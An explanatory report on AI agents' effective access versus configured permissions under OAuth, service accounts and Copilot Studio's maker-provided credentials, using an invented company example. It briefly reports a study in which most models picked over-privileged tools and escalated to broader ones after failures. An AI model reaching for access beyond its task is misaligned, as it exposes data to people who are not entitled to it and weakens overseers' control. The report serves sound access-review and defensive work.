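# Effective access and configured permissions of AI agents that act through inherited credentials

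## How an AI agent gets access to an application

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model chooses the next operation, such as opening a file, changing a customer record or sending a message. Companies connect agents to applications they already use, such as file stores, mail systems and personnel databases. An application treats the agent like any other software and serves a request if it arrives with a valid credential, meaning a password, key or token that ties the request to an account. The account may belong to the person using the agent, the person who built it, or no person. The account's rights determine what the agent can reach, and those rights can be much wider than the agent's own settings suggest.

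### Tool calls and connectors

A language model produces text. A surrounding program lets that text have effects by giving the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes. When the model's output contains a request for a tool, the program runs the tool and returns the result to the model as more text. The model then produces another request or a final answer. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes the same loop, in which the agent may fetch tools and data for the model many times before returning a response.

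The loop matters for access because nobody writes the calls down in advance. A reviewer can list the calls an ordinary integration between two business systems makes by reading its code, but an agent's calls depend on what people ask it and what it reads as it works. Security practice is to give a program only the rights its work needs ("least privilege"). Booth and colleagues asked industry, as an open question, how to do that for an agent whose required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed".

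Most makers of agents pick a connector rather than program the tools themselves. A connector is a packaged link between the agent platform and an application, and it exposes a list of operations. Microsoft offers ready-made connectors for Salesforce, Dropbox, Google services and many others in Copilot Studio, its product for building agents. Each connector offers actions, such as creating a file, and triggers, such as the arrival of a new item. A company can build a custom connector for a system that has none. Agents that only answer questions use connectors too. According to Microsoft, Copilot Studio reaches any knowledge source in another service through a connector.

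The Model Context Protocol (MCP) does a similar job across vendors. An MCP server publishes a list of tools that any agent platform with an MCP client can call. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's development kits. Anthropic created the protocol, so the figure comes from an interested party.

### Why every call carries a credential

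A connector turns each tool call into a network request. The request alone does not prove who sent it, so the sender has to attach proof. For servers that use its authorization scheme over the web, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification requires the client to include its token in every request. The server returns error 401 if the token is missing, invalid or expired, and error 403 if the token is genuine but does not permit the operation.

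The scheme is optional, however. An MCP server that runs as a local process and exchanges text directly with the client is supposed to take its credentials "from the environment" instead, which in practice means whatever keys someone has set up on that machine.

The two error codes correspond to authentication and authorization. Microsoft defines authentication as the process of proving that you are who you say you are. Authorization is the act of granting an authenticated party permission to do something. An employee who signs in to the file store has been authenticated. If she then cannot open the payroll folder because she isn't authorized to, signing in again will not help.

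### OAuth 2.0

Programs used to access a person's data by asking for the person's password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), the standard that most business applications now follow, lists the drawbacks. The program had to store the password. It gained far more access than it needed, and the owner couldn't limit that access to part of the data or a period of time. To shut out one program, the owner had to change the password, which shut out every program that used it.

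OAuth replaces the password with an access token, a string that represents specific permissions for a limited time. Four parties take part. The *resource owner* is the user whose data is requested. The *client* is the application that requests access, which here is the agent platform. The *authorization server* signs users in and issues tokens, and the *resource server* holds the data. An employee usually connects an agent to her company's file store in the following steps.

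1. The agent platform sends her browser to the authorization server, together with the platform's own identifier and the scopes it requests. A scope is a label that limits the kinds of operation a token may be used for.
2. The authorization server signs her in and establishes whether she agrees to the request. This is the consent step.
3. If she agrees, the authorization server sends her browser back to the platform with a short-lived code. Hardt recommends a maximum life of ten minutes, and the platform may use the code only once.
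4. The platform presents the code to the authorization server and receives an access token.
5. The platform sends the token to the file store with each request.
6. The file store checks that the token has not expired and that its scope covers the request, and then serves it.

The user's password never passes through the agent platform, and she doesn't need to be present after signing in. Along with the access token, which lasts an hour in Hardt's sample responses, the authorization server can issue a refresh token. The client can exchange this for new access tokens when the old ones expire, so an agent can keep working weeks after the user signed in.

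Consent is a weaker safeguard than the sequence suggests. According to Microsoft, the prompt mainly shows the permissions that the application requires and the name of its publisher. Once consent is recorded, users normally do not see the prompt again unless somebody revokes the consent, the application requests new permissions, or its developer has coded it to ask at sign-in. Users see no prompt at all if an administrator has consented for the entire organisation, or if the owner of the application that holds the data has approved the client in advance. People may therefore work with an agent connected to their files without ever having seen what it requested.

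Scopes are text strings, and whoever runs the OAuth authorization server defines what they mean. Microsoft Graph is the interface through which programs reach files, mail and calendars in Microsoft's cloud. Its scope names combine a resource, an operation and an optional constraint. `User.Read` lets an application read the signed-in user's profile. `Files.Read.All` covers reading files, and "All" marks the widest extent. Some constraints are tighter, such as `Application.ReadWrite.OwnedBy`, which covers only applications that the client created or owns. But a typical scope names a type of resource and a type of operation, without listing individual files.

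The authorization server may grant fewer scopes than the client requested, but it must then tell the client which ones it granted. If a token lacks a scope that a call needs, an MCP server should name the missing scope in its 403 response. The client can then repeat authorization to request a token that combines the scopes it requested earlier with the new one. An agent can accumulate scopes this way as it takes on new tasks, and nothing in the procedure removes them later.

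The Model Context Protocol (MCP) also adds a second credential in many set-ups. An MCP server must accept only tokens issued for it and must not pass other tokens along. A server that provides access to a separate file store therefore needs another credential for the store, and the store grants access based on that credential's rights.

### Delegated and application permissions

`Files.Read.All` is a Microsoft permission that comes in two types, delegated and application. The delegated type lets an application act for a signed-in user and read only the files that user can already read. The application type lets an application act as itself, with no user signed in, and read any file in the organisation. Microsoft uses the same name for both, so someone who sees `Files.Read.All` on a settings page also needs to know the type to tell which files the agent can read.

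Users can often consent to delegated permissions over their own data, unless company policy forbids it, but application permissions need an administrator's consent. For Microsoft Graph, only the two administrator roles with the most authority over consent can grant application permissions. Microsoft blocks some high-risk Graph permissions outright for identities registered in its directory as agents, and a request that includes one fails with an error.

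An investigator can tell delegated and application access apart by examining the token. According to Microsoft, delegated tokens in its system carry their permissions in a field named `scp`, while application tokens have no `scp` field and carry theirs in `roles`. An application token comes only from the "client credentials" flow, in which the application proves its own identity to the authorization server without the browser and consent steps described above.

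According to Microsoft, a delegated request must pass two separate authorization checks. The client needs the right scope, and the user needs rights to the data. With an application permission, there is no user, so the second check does not apply.

### Service accounts

A service account is a non-human account that software uses to sign in to other systems. Google Cloud recommends service accounts for programs that have to act without an end user's involvement. Its service accounts have no passwords, and nobody can sign in with one through a browser. According to Google Cloud's *Service accounts overview*, a program that signs in as a service account can reach everything the account is allowed to reach. An administrator can also allow a service account to sign in as individual users of Google's office software, and the program's access then depends on those users' rights.

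An application permission is a kind of right, while a service account is a kind of identity. They have a similar effect for the person asking the agent a question, because in both cases the request is made without using that person's own rights.

### How the application decides

Once the application has accepted the credential, it looks up what the account it belongs to may do. The oldest method is the access control list, which IDPro, an association of identity-management professionals, defines as a statement of who or what may or may not use a resource. A folder's list might contain three names and a group. Groups save administrators from naming everyone, because giving "Finance" access gives it to whoever is currently in Finance. Roles bundle rights by job, so an "Editor" can change files and a "Viewer" can only read them.

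A person's access usually comes from several such grants. According to Microsoft, a user may be able to open a file because she created it, a colleague shared it with her, she belongs to a team that has it, or an administrator gave her a role. If a manager adds her to a new team on Monday, a program that holds her delegated token can read that team's files that day, provided its scopes cover reading files. This happens without anyone changing the agent's settings and without a new consent prompt.

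Applications can also get access to protected data outside the consent system. Microsoft warns administrators about this and names several role systems in its own cloud that grant such access. An accurate list of the permissions an agent obtained by consent can therefore omit some of what the agent is allowed to do.

The agent's written instructions do not affect what an application lets it access. If a maker tells the agent to stay within one folder, that instruction goes to the language model and not to the file store. The file store receives a request with a token, and grants or denies it based on the token and its own access lists.

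### Priya, Tom and 10,000 files

From here on, this report uses the example of an invented company whose file store holds 10,000 files. Priya, a manager in human resources, can read 4,000 of them and edit 1,000 of those. She is tired of answering the same questions about leave and expenses, so she builds an agent to answer them from 40 policy files. She adds a connector to the file store, writes an instruction to answer from the policy files, and publishes the agent to the staff.

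Tom, an employee who uses it, can read 600 files in the store. Priya can also read 500 of these, but not the other 100. The 40 policy files are among the 500 they can both read, so Tom could look up every policy himself.

Tom types a question about parental leave. To call the file store, the agent needs a credential. It might use Tom's own sign-in, a service account's credential, or Priya's sign-in, which some platforms save and use for everyone who talks to the agent. Tom and Priya can both open the policy files, so his answer may well be the same whichever of their sign-ins the agent uses. But Tom can ask other questions, and which of the store's 9,960 other files he can reach through the agent may depend on the credential.

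## Configured permissions and effective access defined

Suppose the settings page for Priya's agent lists one connector, one operation for reading files and one scope, `Files.Read.All`. The page looks the same whether the agent signs in to the file store as Tom or as Priya, so it doesn't show how many of the other 9,960 files Tom can reach. We therefore need separate terms for the settings and for what the file store would allow.

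*Configured permissions* are the OAuth scopes, roles, connectors and tool list in an agent's settings. Somebody entered or approved each item, and it stays there until somebody changes it.

*Effective access* is the set of operations on particular objects that would succeed if the agent attempted them now. Each member is a pair, such as (read, parental-leave policy), and an agent that has this pair may still lack (edit, parental-leave policy). An operation counts even if the agent has never tried it, so an agent that has opened 12 files since its launch can have effective access to 4,000. The set changes whenever the account's rights change.

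### Why a scope seldom names objects

A client asks for a scope by sending a short string. *RFC 9396* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell) describes this as sufficient for a request to read somebody's profile, but not for a request to read directory A and write to file X, or to transfer 45 euros to one merchant. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) describes the same limitation for agents: a scope can permit calls to a transfer function but cannot restrict them to a $100 payment to Bob. The server that receives the token cannot distinguish the payment the user wanted from any other payment the scope covers. Some scopes don't name an operation. Connect2id's *How to define and manage OAuth 2.0 scopes* lists a user's roles and entitlements among the things a scope can represent.

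Broad labels are practical because they need no updating when files change. Staff add and delete files all day, so a token that listed files individually would soon be out of date. With `Files.Read.All`, the file store works out which files the label covers when each request arrives.

RFC 9396 offers a more exact alternative, a structured request that can list actions, kinds of data, locations and a specific resource's identifier. If one entry lists "read" and "write" as actions and "contacts" and "photos" as kinds of data, the client is asking for all four combinations. A client that wants only to read contacts and write photos has to send two entries, and the approved token carries the permissions from both. However, each application defines its own entries, and Lodderstedt and colleagues acknowledge that there is no standard way to compare two arbitrary requests. *Beyond OAuth* adds that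 every call would still need its own grant, which amounts to asking the user to confirm each step.

Microsoft's file stores, SharePoint and OneDrive, already let administrators limit an application to named objects. Most Microsoft scopes take effect as soon as somebody consents, but a "Selected" scope grants no access until somebody also assigns the application a role on a particular site, list, folder or file. The store records each assignment as a combination of application, resource and role, and the scope does not list the files. An agent with `Files.SelectedOperations.Selected` may therefore be able to read 40 files, 4,000 or none with the same list of scopes.

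The protocols that connect agents to tools and to each other are no more exact. According to the survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and the Agent-to-Agent protocol standardise only coarse scopes. The finer controls in the survey come from research systems such as AIP, which uses signed credentials to tie an agent's authority to specific calls.

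### The intersection rule

A delegated permission does not list the objects it covers, so the user's rights determine them. Microsoft's *Develop delegated permissions strategy* uses "effective permission" to mean the overlap between what the user may do and what the application may do. This overlap limits every delegated call.

The rule limits both the application and the user. An administrator can grant an application `User.ReadWrite.All`, which covers every profile in the organisation, but an ordinary employee still cannot use it to edit a colleague's profile. Priya can edit 1,000 files herself, but she cannot edit any of them through an application whose scopes cover only reading.

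An application permission is not limited by any user's permissions, only by what the application has been granted. `Files.Read.All` lets the application read every file in the organisation, while a Selected scope limits it to the resources on which it holds a role.

The intersection rule treats whoever signed in as the user, and that may not be the person asking. If the platform saves Priya's sign-in and uses it for Tom's question, the file store intersects the agent's scopes with Priya's rights. It applies the rule correctly and can still return a file that Tom is not allowed to open.

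Okta's *An AI agent is not a service app* (2026) sets three conditions for an effective permission: the agent holds it, the user holds it, and the resource offers it. To show what happens when the user's permissions are left out, Okta, which sells identity-management software, set up a finance server with three scopes: one to read your own salary, one to read everybody's, and one to change anybody's. Charlie, an engineer, was entitled only to read his own. Alice, who plans compensation, could read all salaries but not change them. Bob, in the finance chief's office, could do everything.

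Okta then registered the same agent in two ways. As an ordinary service application, the agent received every scope it requested. Charlie's agent got a token for reading and changing all salaries, and Alice's got one for changing them. When Okta gave the agent its own identity, linked to the user, the authorization server refused those requests. Bob's agent received all three scopes either way, as it should have.

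The over-wide token still named Charlie as its user, so a name in a token doesn't prove that anyone has compared the scopes with that person's rights. Okta sells the arrangement that did better, and its evidence is the tokens its server issued. The danger also depends on whether the finance server accepts the scopes it receives without checking them against the user's rights. A server that looked up Charlie's own rights at each call, as Microsoft's file stores do for delegated requests, would have refused him the other salaries.

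### One tool with four credentials

Priya's agent has a single tool, which reads files. Its effective access depends on which of four credentials it uses.

The scope of Tom's delegated token covers reading all files, but Tom can read only 600, so an agent using the token can read only those 600. With Priya's stored sign-in, the agent can read the 4,000 files she can read. Tom can open 500 of those himself, so the agent gains access to 3,500 files that he cannot open. It also loses access to the 100 files that Tom can read and Priya cannot.

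With an organisation-wide application permission, the agent can read all 10,000 files, regardless of the user's rights. The company could instead give the agent its own identity with a read role on the 40 policy files, and have the store limit it to those the user can also read. The agent could then read all 40 when acting for Tom, who has access to them all, but only 35 when acting for a new employee whose account can open only 35 of them.

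| Credential | Files the agent can read | Beyond Tom's own rights | Beyond the 40 files the task needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom's delegated token | 600 | 0 | 560 |
| Priya's stored sign-in | 4,000 | 3,500 | 3,960 |
| Organisation-wide application permission | 10,000 | 9,400 | 9,960 |
| Agent identity limited to 40 files, intersected with Tom's rights | 40 | 0 | 0 |

*Excess access* is effective access beyond a stated baseline. The last two columns use different baselines, so they show different amounts of excess access for Tom's token. The token gives the agent nothing beyond Tom's own rights, but it gives access to 560 more files than the task needs. A reviewer who reports that an agent has no excess access should say which baseline they used.

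In a shared conversation, the baseline should be what every participant is allowed to see. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes a chief financial officer whose agent answers questions in a chat channel. Because she can read salaries, the agent can too, and it may reveal them to channel members who cannot. The same problem arises when Tom shares a channel with Priya. His token lets the agent read 600 files, but Priya is allowed to see only 500 of them, so the agent can safely quote only those 500 there. OAuth is designed for one user at a time, and agents have no standard method for finding the access that several users have in common.

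Now suppose Priya turns on the connector's edit operation and consents to a scope that covers writing. Under her sign-in, the agent gains 1,000 pairs, one for each file she can edit, and its effective access grows from 4,000 pairs to 5,000. It still reaches the same 4,000 files, so a reviewer who counted files would miss the change. Tom can now ask the agent to edit any of the 1,000 files Priya can edit, including ones he couldn't open himself.

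### The general formula

For a single tool *t*, effective access is the overlap of three sets of (operation, object) pairs:

*E*(*t*) = *T*(*t*) ∩ *S*(*t*) ∩ *R*(*t*)

- *T*(*t*) contains the pairs that the tool can request.
- *S*(*t*) contains the pairs that the credential's scopes cover, including any limit to selected objects.
- *R*(*t*) contains the pairs that the application allows to the account behind the credential, after it has taken account of groups, roles, shares and denials.

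For a delegated permission, *R*(*t*) consists of the signed-in user's rights. For an application permission, it consists of the rights the organisation has granted to the application itself. In the 40-file case, *S*(*t*) has 40 pairs and *R*(*t*) has Tom's 600 read pairs.

An agent with several tools has the union of what each tool reaches:

*E* = *E*(1) ∪ *E*(2) ∪ … ∪ *E*(*n*)

Effective access is the union of what the agent's tools can reach, because the agent can choose any tool and needs only one to work. Suppose one read tool uses Tom's token, which reaches 600 files, and another uses Priya's stored sign-in, which reaches 4,000. If 500 files are common to both, the agent can read 600 + 4,000 − 500 = 4,100 files. Removing the tool that uses Tom's token lowers the total by 100, while removing the other lowers it to 600. Adding a tool with limited access doesn't reduce the access the existing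 tools provide.

*AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) found this effect in coding agents. The paper lists 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the working folder or reading a credentials file, and reports which ones each agent could bring about in each of its modes. One of the agents, OpenCode, has a Plan mode that restricts the main agent's file editor. Plan mode could still bring about the same 537 outcomes as the less restricted Build mode, because it keeps the command shell, which can also change files. Google's Gemini CLI has a Plan mode that removes the shell, and it could bring about only 76 outcomes, against 552 in the agent's other modes. The counts depend on the choice of outcomes and concern coding tools rather than business connectors, but the same effect can occur in any agent with more than one route to the same object.

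The study also shows that the words "would succeed" are hard to apply when an operation needs approval. In two modes of OpenAI's Codex, 279 of the 597 achievable outcomes needed approval from the user or from a second model. In Full Access mode, Codex could achieve all 599 outcomes without approval. An inventory of effective access should therefore list operations that require approval separately. Otherwise it will assume either that nobody is there to approve them or that approval is always given.

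The formula covers only direct calls. An agent that can read a file containing another account's key may gain further access by using that key.

### Unused permissions, model behaviour and instructions

Effective access is easy to confuse with overprivilege, a measure that many companies already use. Microsoft's *Reducing overprivileged permissions and apps* defines an application as overprivileged if it has an unused or reducible permission. A calendar app that holds `Files.ReadWrite.All` but never calls a file operation has an unused permission. If the app reads files but never changes them, the permission is reducible, because `Files.Read.All` would be enough. Microsoft's Dev Proxy tool records an app's requests and lists the scopes on its token that those requests did not need.

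These checks compare permissions with calls. Priya's agent makes the same calls under the same scope whether it uses Tom's sign-in or hers, so the checks give the same result whether it can reach 600 files or 4,000. Microsoft also reports that apps fully use only 10% of their permissions, but it gives no date or method for the figure, which doesn't measure how many objects the permissions reach.

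An unused permission may add nothing to an agent's effective access. If the token covers writing but the connector exposes only a read operation, the agent cannot write. The permission is still worth removing, because someone who stole the token could use it to write. Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them, and the connector's limits would not apply to the thief.

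Effective access also does not depend on how well the model behaves. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) reports on eleven models that could choose between a sufficient low-privilege tool and more powerful ones. Most used over-privileged tools noticeably often, and many switched to broader tools after a failure. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10% on the study's measure. A company that switched to one of these three models might see fewer unnecessary calls, but its applications would still accept the same calls as before.

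Priya's instruction to answer from the policy files sets the agent's *assigned authority*, the part of its effective access that it is supposed to use for the task. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) uses *P* for the actions a platform permits and *D* for the part of *P* that the instructions assign. Access control enforces *P*, while only process, review and convention keep an agent within *D*. With the read tool and Priya's stored sign-in, *P* has 4,000 pairs and *D* has 40. Rewording the instruction does not change *P*.

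### Can a reviewer rely on the scope as an upper bound?

For a single tool, the scope is an upper bound on what an agent can do, because *E*(*t*) can never be larger than *S*(*t*). If none of an agent's credentials covers writing, the agent cannot write, and a reviewer who has the full list of scopes can establish that without examining any files. A reviewer might defend the settings page on this ground, arguing that an agent can never do more than its scopes allow, so a company that has approved the scopes has already accepted the worst case.

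For read permissions, the bound is often too loose to help. The worst case for `Files.Read.All` in Priya's company is 10,000 files, but an agent with that permission could actually reach 600, 4,000 or 10,000, depending on the version. If the company assumes that every such agent can read everything, it will reject the harmless version that uses Tom's token. Accepting the scope because Tom's version is harmless would mean accepting the other two versions too.

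The bound fails altogether when access can come from a source the declaration does not cover. In Amazon's cloud, a permissions boundary sets the maximum that the policies attached to a user can grant. AWS's guide *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities* describes a user, Nikhil, whose boundary does not mention Secrets Manager, the service that stores passwords and keys. He can still retrieve a secret if a policy attached to that secret allows him to. The boundary would stop him only if it explicitly denied the operation. AWS applies different rules to roles and temporary sessions, so a reviewer also has to know which kind of identity the agent uses.

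A company should also check when it last read the declaration. In Okta's test, the service application obtained a wider scope simply by requesting it, so a list of scopes made the day before would have understated what the agent could do.

### "Effective" in ordinary access control

Another objection is that "effective access" is only a vendor's phrase for ordinary access control. The idea is indeed ordinary. AWS uses "effective permissions" to mean the permissions that any user or role has as a result of all the policies that affect it.

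The distinction between configured permissions and effective access is older than the companies selling security for agents. In *Paradigm Regained* (2003), Miller and Shapiro separated permission from authority, adapting a distinction that Bishop and Snyder drew in 1979. In their example, Alice has permission to read a password file and Bob does not. If Alice sends Bob copies, he has authority to read the file, because he can get its contents through her.

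Miller and Shapiro also explain why programs so often have more access than they use. The Unix command `cp foo.txt bar.txt` passes two file names to a copying program as text. Because the user might name any of her files, the program must be able to open all of them. With `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the command shell opens the two files first and gives the program access only to those, which is all it needs. An agent that receives a question in words and then looks for the right file is in the same position as `cp`, so some of its wide access follows from the way people instruct it.

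Agents make effective access harder to calculate. In a conventional access review, the reviewer starts from an account and works out what it can reach. An agent's account may change with the person making the request, and two of its tools may use different accounts at once. The reviewer therefore has to establish which credential each tool uses before applying the usual method.

The terminology is not settled, but the closest term to effective access is "effective permissions". NHIMG, an industry group for non-human identities, defines it as the access an agent or service account actually has after inheritance, scope and policy are resolved. Microsoft defines it as the overlap between the user's permissions and the application's, which fits only delegated calls.

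"Effective authority" is usually wider. *Overpermissioned AI Agents* (Aman A., 2026), a marketing page from the vendor Obsidian Security, contrasts the term with "theoretical configuration" and uses it to include chains of trust between applications. The page describes an agent whose settings show one document library, while its creator's credentials can read every site in the organisation. It names no company, so the example illustrates the term but does not show how common the problem is.

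Microsoft uses "blast radius" to mean the damage a security breach would cause. That damage depends on effective access, but also on how sensitive the data is and how soon somebody notices the breach. An agent that can read 4,000 canteen menus has a smaller blast radius than one that can read a single payroll file.

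## Agents that run on their maker's credentials

Priya's stored sign-in lets her agent read 3,500 files that Tom cannot open. Microsoft Copilot Studio is the best-documented product that lets makers run agents on their own credentials. Microsoft calls this "maker-provided credentials" on some pages and "author authentication" on others, and the vendor Obsidian Security calls it "maker mode". The alternative is end-user credentials, where the agent calls the application with the sign-in of whoever is talking to it.

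### From Priya's sign-in to Tom's answer

Copilot Studio is part of Power Platform, Microsoft's family of tools for building software with little programming. Microsoft's *Use Power Platform connectors as tools* explains how a maker sets up a connector. Priya's agent goes from set-up to answer in the following steps.

1. Priya opens her agent's Tools page, selects the connector for the file store and adds the operation that reads files.
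2. If she has no connection to the store yet, she creates one by signing in. Power Platform keeps the connection for later use.
3. In the tool's additional details, she sets "Credentials to use" to "Maker-provided credentials".
4. She publishes the agent and shares it with the staff.
5. Tom asks a question. The model requests the read tool, and the tool calls the file store through Priya's connection.
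6. The file store authenticates Priya, checks her rights and returns the file. The agent uses it to answer Tom.

Tom may well have signed in before asking his question. The first step in Microsoft's instructions for maker-provided credentials is to put the agent on a channel that authenticates its users, such as Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat program. But that sign-in only controls whether Tom can talk to the agent. The agent doesn't use his account when it calls the file store. Microsoft warns administrators that a user might therefore retrieve information or perform actions "that only the maker's account is permitted to do".

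The tool can keep using Priya's sign-in when Tom asks, even if she is away. Microsoft writes that Copilot Studio "doesn't store any credentials" in a passage about users' own sign-ins, but its page for administrators refers to "stored maker credentials". Both statements can be true if the stored sign-in belongs to the Power Platform connection rather than to Copilot Studio itself.

Priya can also share the connection separately from the agent by giving a colleague the "Can use + share" permission in Power Platform. A reviewer who wants to know who can act with her rights should therefore check both the connection's and the agent's sharing lists.

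### Who can use the agent

The number of people who gain access through Priya depends on where she publishes the agent. *Inside Copilot Studio*, by BeyondTrust, which sells access-management software, describes a hypothetical bot in the chat program Slack that answers questions about tickets in Jira, a work-tracking system. If the bot uses its maker's Jira sign-in and the company opens it to everyone on its Slack, guest subcontractors can query Jira with an employee's rights.

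A Microsoft security post from February 2026 describes a help-desk agent built by a member of the support team. The maker connects it to a company database through a Model Context Protocol (MCP) tool, then turns off authentication for the agent because only colleagues will use it. Microsoft says agents like this are surprisingly common in real companies but gives no count.

Copilot Studio provides a demo website for testing agents, which anyone with the link can open if the maker has chosen no authentication. In *Securing Copilot Studio*, the security vendor Pluto Security reports finding three production agents on such sites within seconds by searching a public index of internet-connected systems. It also reports that an anonymous visitor could do everything an authenticated user could, except run the Computer Use tool, which operates websites and desktop programs through their screens.

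According to Microsoft's list of channels, the demo website doesn't support user authentication for tools. A tool that needs a sign-in therefore can't use the visitor's credentials there and can work only with a stored credential. Pluto's search shows that companies leave production agents on these sites, but it doesn't show that the three agents used their makers' credentials.

### Why makers choose their own credentials

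End-user credentials require every user to have an account in the application and sign in to it. In January 2026, a maker posted about this problem on Microsoft's question-and-answer forum. His agent used ServiceNow, a system for managing IT requests, to answer questions, and it kept asking his colleagues to sign in with their own ServiceNow accounts. He thought his read-only access was enough for everyone. After a co-worker told him about the "Credentials to use" setting, he switched it to maker-provided credentials and the agent worked.

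Microsoft recommends author authentication for low-risk tools, such as one that looks up the support team's phone number by postal code or fetches a weather forecast. It recommends user authentication if the company needs to restrict data to particular people or groups.

The phone-number tool is low-risk because it can request very little. In the formula *E*(*t*) = *T*(*t*) ∩ *S*(*t*) ∩ *R*(*t*), maker-provided credentials set *R*(*t*) to the maker's rights, which may be very wide. But if the tool accepts only a postal code and returns only a phone number, *T*(*t*) is tiny, and so is effective access. If Priya replaced her general read tool with one that could fetch only the 40 policy files, the agent could read nothing else under her sign-in. The new employee whose account can open only 35 of the 40 would still gain five files through the agent, but the company might well accept that for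 leave and expenses policies.

Read-only access, which reassured the maker on the forum, doesn't narrow the set of files in this way.

### What the agent's Entra identity shows

An administrator who wants to know what an agent can do may start with Entra, Microsoft's directory of users and applications. According to Microsoft's *App registration, agent identities, and authentication for Copilot Studio*, new agents receive an Entra Agent ID, an identity in that directory, if the company has enabled the feature for the Power Platform environment. An environment is a container for agents, apps and data that administrators manage under common rules.

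When a maker publishes an agent, Copilot Studio attaches scopes to this identity. These scopes describe which connectors the agent is set up to use. They are not data permissions such as `Mail.Read` or `Files.Read.All`, which an administrator might expect to find on an application's page in Entra. The scope depends on how the maker added the connector.

| What the maker adds | Scope on the agent's identity | What it covers |
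|---|---|---|
| A whole connector | `Operations.Execute.All` | Every operation the connector exposes |
| Specific connector actions | One scope for each operation | Only the chosen operations |
| A connector without detailed scopes | Azure API Connections `Runtime.All` | A generic permission to use the connector |
| A custom connector, MCP server or REST API tool | None | Nothing |

`Operations.Execute.All` may grant less access than its name suggests, because it covers only the operations that the connector exposes. That could be two operations for reading a calendar, or it could include deleting and sharing files. An administrator has to look up the connector's list of operations to know what the scope allows.

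The single-operation scopes are more informative because they name the operations. If Priya adds only the operation that reads files, her agent's identity shows a scope for that operation and none for editing. But in Microsoft's account, the scopes depend on the connector and the actions the maker chose, not on whose credentials the tool uses, so the entry would be the same under Tom's sign-in as under Priya's.

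The generic fallback scope doesn't specify which operations or data it covers. An agent that uses an older connector may have this scope because the connector doesn't support finer ones.

This list omits some connections. According to Microsoft, custom connectors, MCP servers and REST API tools (which call another program's web interface directly) do not add permissions to the agent's Entra identity. The page's example of a connector with scopes is "Work IQ Calendar MCP Connector", so the MCP exclusion apparently covers servers that makers add themselves but not Microsoft's packaged connectors. The help-desk agent with a database behind its own MCP server could therefore have an empty permissions page.

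Agents that predate the new identities have empty pages for another reason. They still use ordinary application registrations, to which Copilot Studio attaches no scopes. Microsoft points out that a token issued to such a registration has no access to customer data. However, an older version of Priya's agent would still have her access to the file store, because it would call the store through her connection.

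### Does the connector runtime make up for this?

Microsoft responds that the scopes were never meant to control access alone. The connector runtime, the service that passes each call from the agent to the application, checks whether the customer's policies allow the agent to use the connector. These policies can approve or block whole connectors, and administrators can also disable individual actions. Microsoft adds that an attacker who obtained an agent's identity could not use its connector scopes to call Outlook or Microsoft Graph directly, because the runtime handles every call. Nobody in the customer's organisation, including its administrators, can generate tokens for the new identities.

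This is a good defence against theft of the agent's identity, but it does much less to restrict Tom, whose question goes through the runtime in the normal way. If the company has approved the file-store connector and its read operation, the runtime lets the call through, and the file store then checks Priya's rights. Microsoft does not describe any step in which the runtime checks whether Tom may read the requested file. Connector policies can restrict what a tool can request, for example by blocking edits or all access to the file store, but they cannot limit the agent to the files that Tom may read.

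Administrators can also apply Conditional Access to the agent's identity, which lets them set rules for when Entra will issue a token, such as only from certain networks or when the risk level is low. Entra currently enforces these rules for an agent's connector calls only when the agent runs in Teams. On other channels, administrators can see the scopes, but the calls use the older Power Platform sign-in path and Entra doesn't evaluate the rules. The consulting firm Simform describes the same limit in a later account, using the example of a company whose rule applies to its Teams agents but not to the agent on its public website. Even where Entra enforces the rules, they restrict only the circumstances of a call, so an agent that satisfies them can still read every file its maker can.

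### Which credential is the default?

Security vendors and Microsoft disagree about whether Copilot Studio uses the maker's credentials by default, partly because people use "default" to describe two different settings.

An environment-level setting controls which credentials makers may choose. Microsoft states that both end-user and maker-provided credentials are enabled by default, so makers can choose either if their company hasn't changed the setting. Each tool also has a setting that determines which option is already selected when a maker adds the tool.

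Ordinary connector tools appear to use end-user credentials by default. Microsoft's instructions for connectors give that default, as does an earlier copy of the page. The maker on the forum had to change the setting before his agent would use his ServiceNow access. *Copilot Studio MCP Integration*, a set-up guide from the software vendor Optrix, suggests that makers open the tool's details and pick maker-provided credentials, which would be unnecessary if Copilot Studio had already selected them. The guide presents sharing the maker's access with everyone who uses the agent as the purpose of the setting, and doesn't warn about it.

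Microsoft's February 2026 post gives two accounts of whose credentials Copilot Studio tools use by default. It says that Copilot Studio configures tools to use end-user credentials by default, and that an automatic security scan warns makers who switch to their own. It also says that makers might use author authentication, which runs a tool on the maker's credentials, because it is "the default setting of certain tools", but it doesn't name those tools.

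Computer Use probably runs on the agent maker's credentials by default. Pluto Security lists this as the default setting and recommends changing it to end-user credentials for production. If that is right, Microsoft's two statements can both be true, because end-user credentials would be the general rule and Computer Use an exception.

BeyondTrust reports that Copilot Studio "often" preselects maker-provided credentials, which is also consistent with a default that varies between tools. In TechNadu's *How Microsoft Copilot Studio Creator Permissions Expand the Blast Radius*, BeyondTrust researcher Simon Maxwell-Stewart says without qualification that the product defaults to the creator's credentials. Obsidian Security makes the same general claim about connectors. For ordinary connectors, this claim conflicts with Microsoft's instructions and with the experience of the maker on the forum.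 Microsoft may have changed some screens, and the screens may differ between tools, but nobody has published a list of each tool's default. BeyondTrust and Obsidian also sell products that address the problem.

The exception is narrow but important. Computer Use left preview in May 2026, according to Microsoft's release plan. Pluto reports that by default the tool can open any website or application and runs without asking the user. A file connector limits an agent to a list of operations, whereas a tool that clicks and types can attempt any action available on the screen. If it also signs in as the maker, the maker's own rights may be almost the only limit on the agent.

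A reviewer can easily settle the dispute for an individual agent by reading the "Credentials to use" setting, which records what the maker or the platform chose. The reviewer should check it for every tool, because tools in the same agent can have different settings.

### Blocking maker-provided credentials

Administrators can take the choice away from makers. In the Power Platform admin center, the "Control maker credential options" setting lets them allow end-user credentials, maker-provided credentials or both. It applies to an environment or a group of environments.

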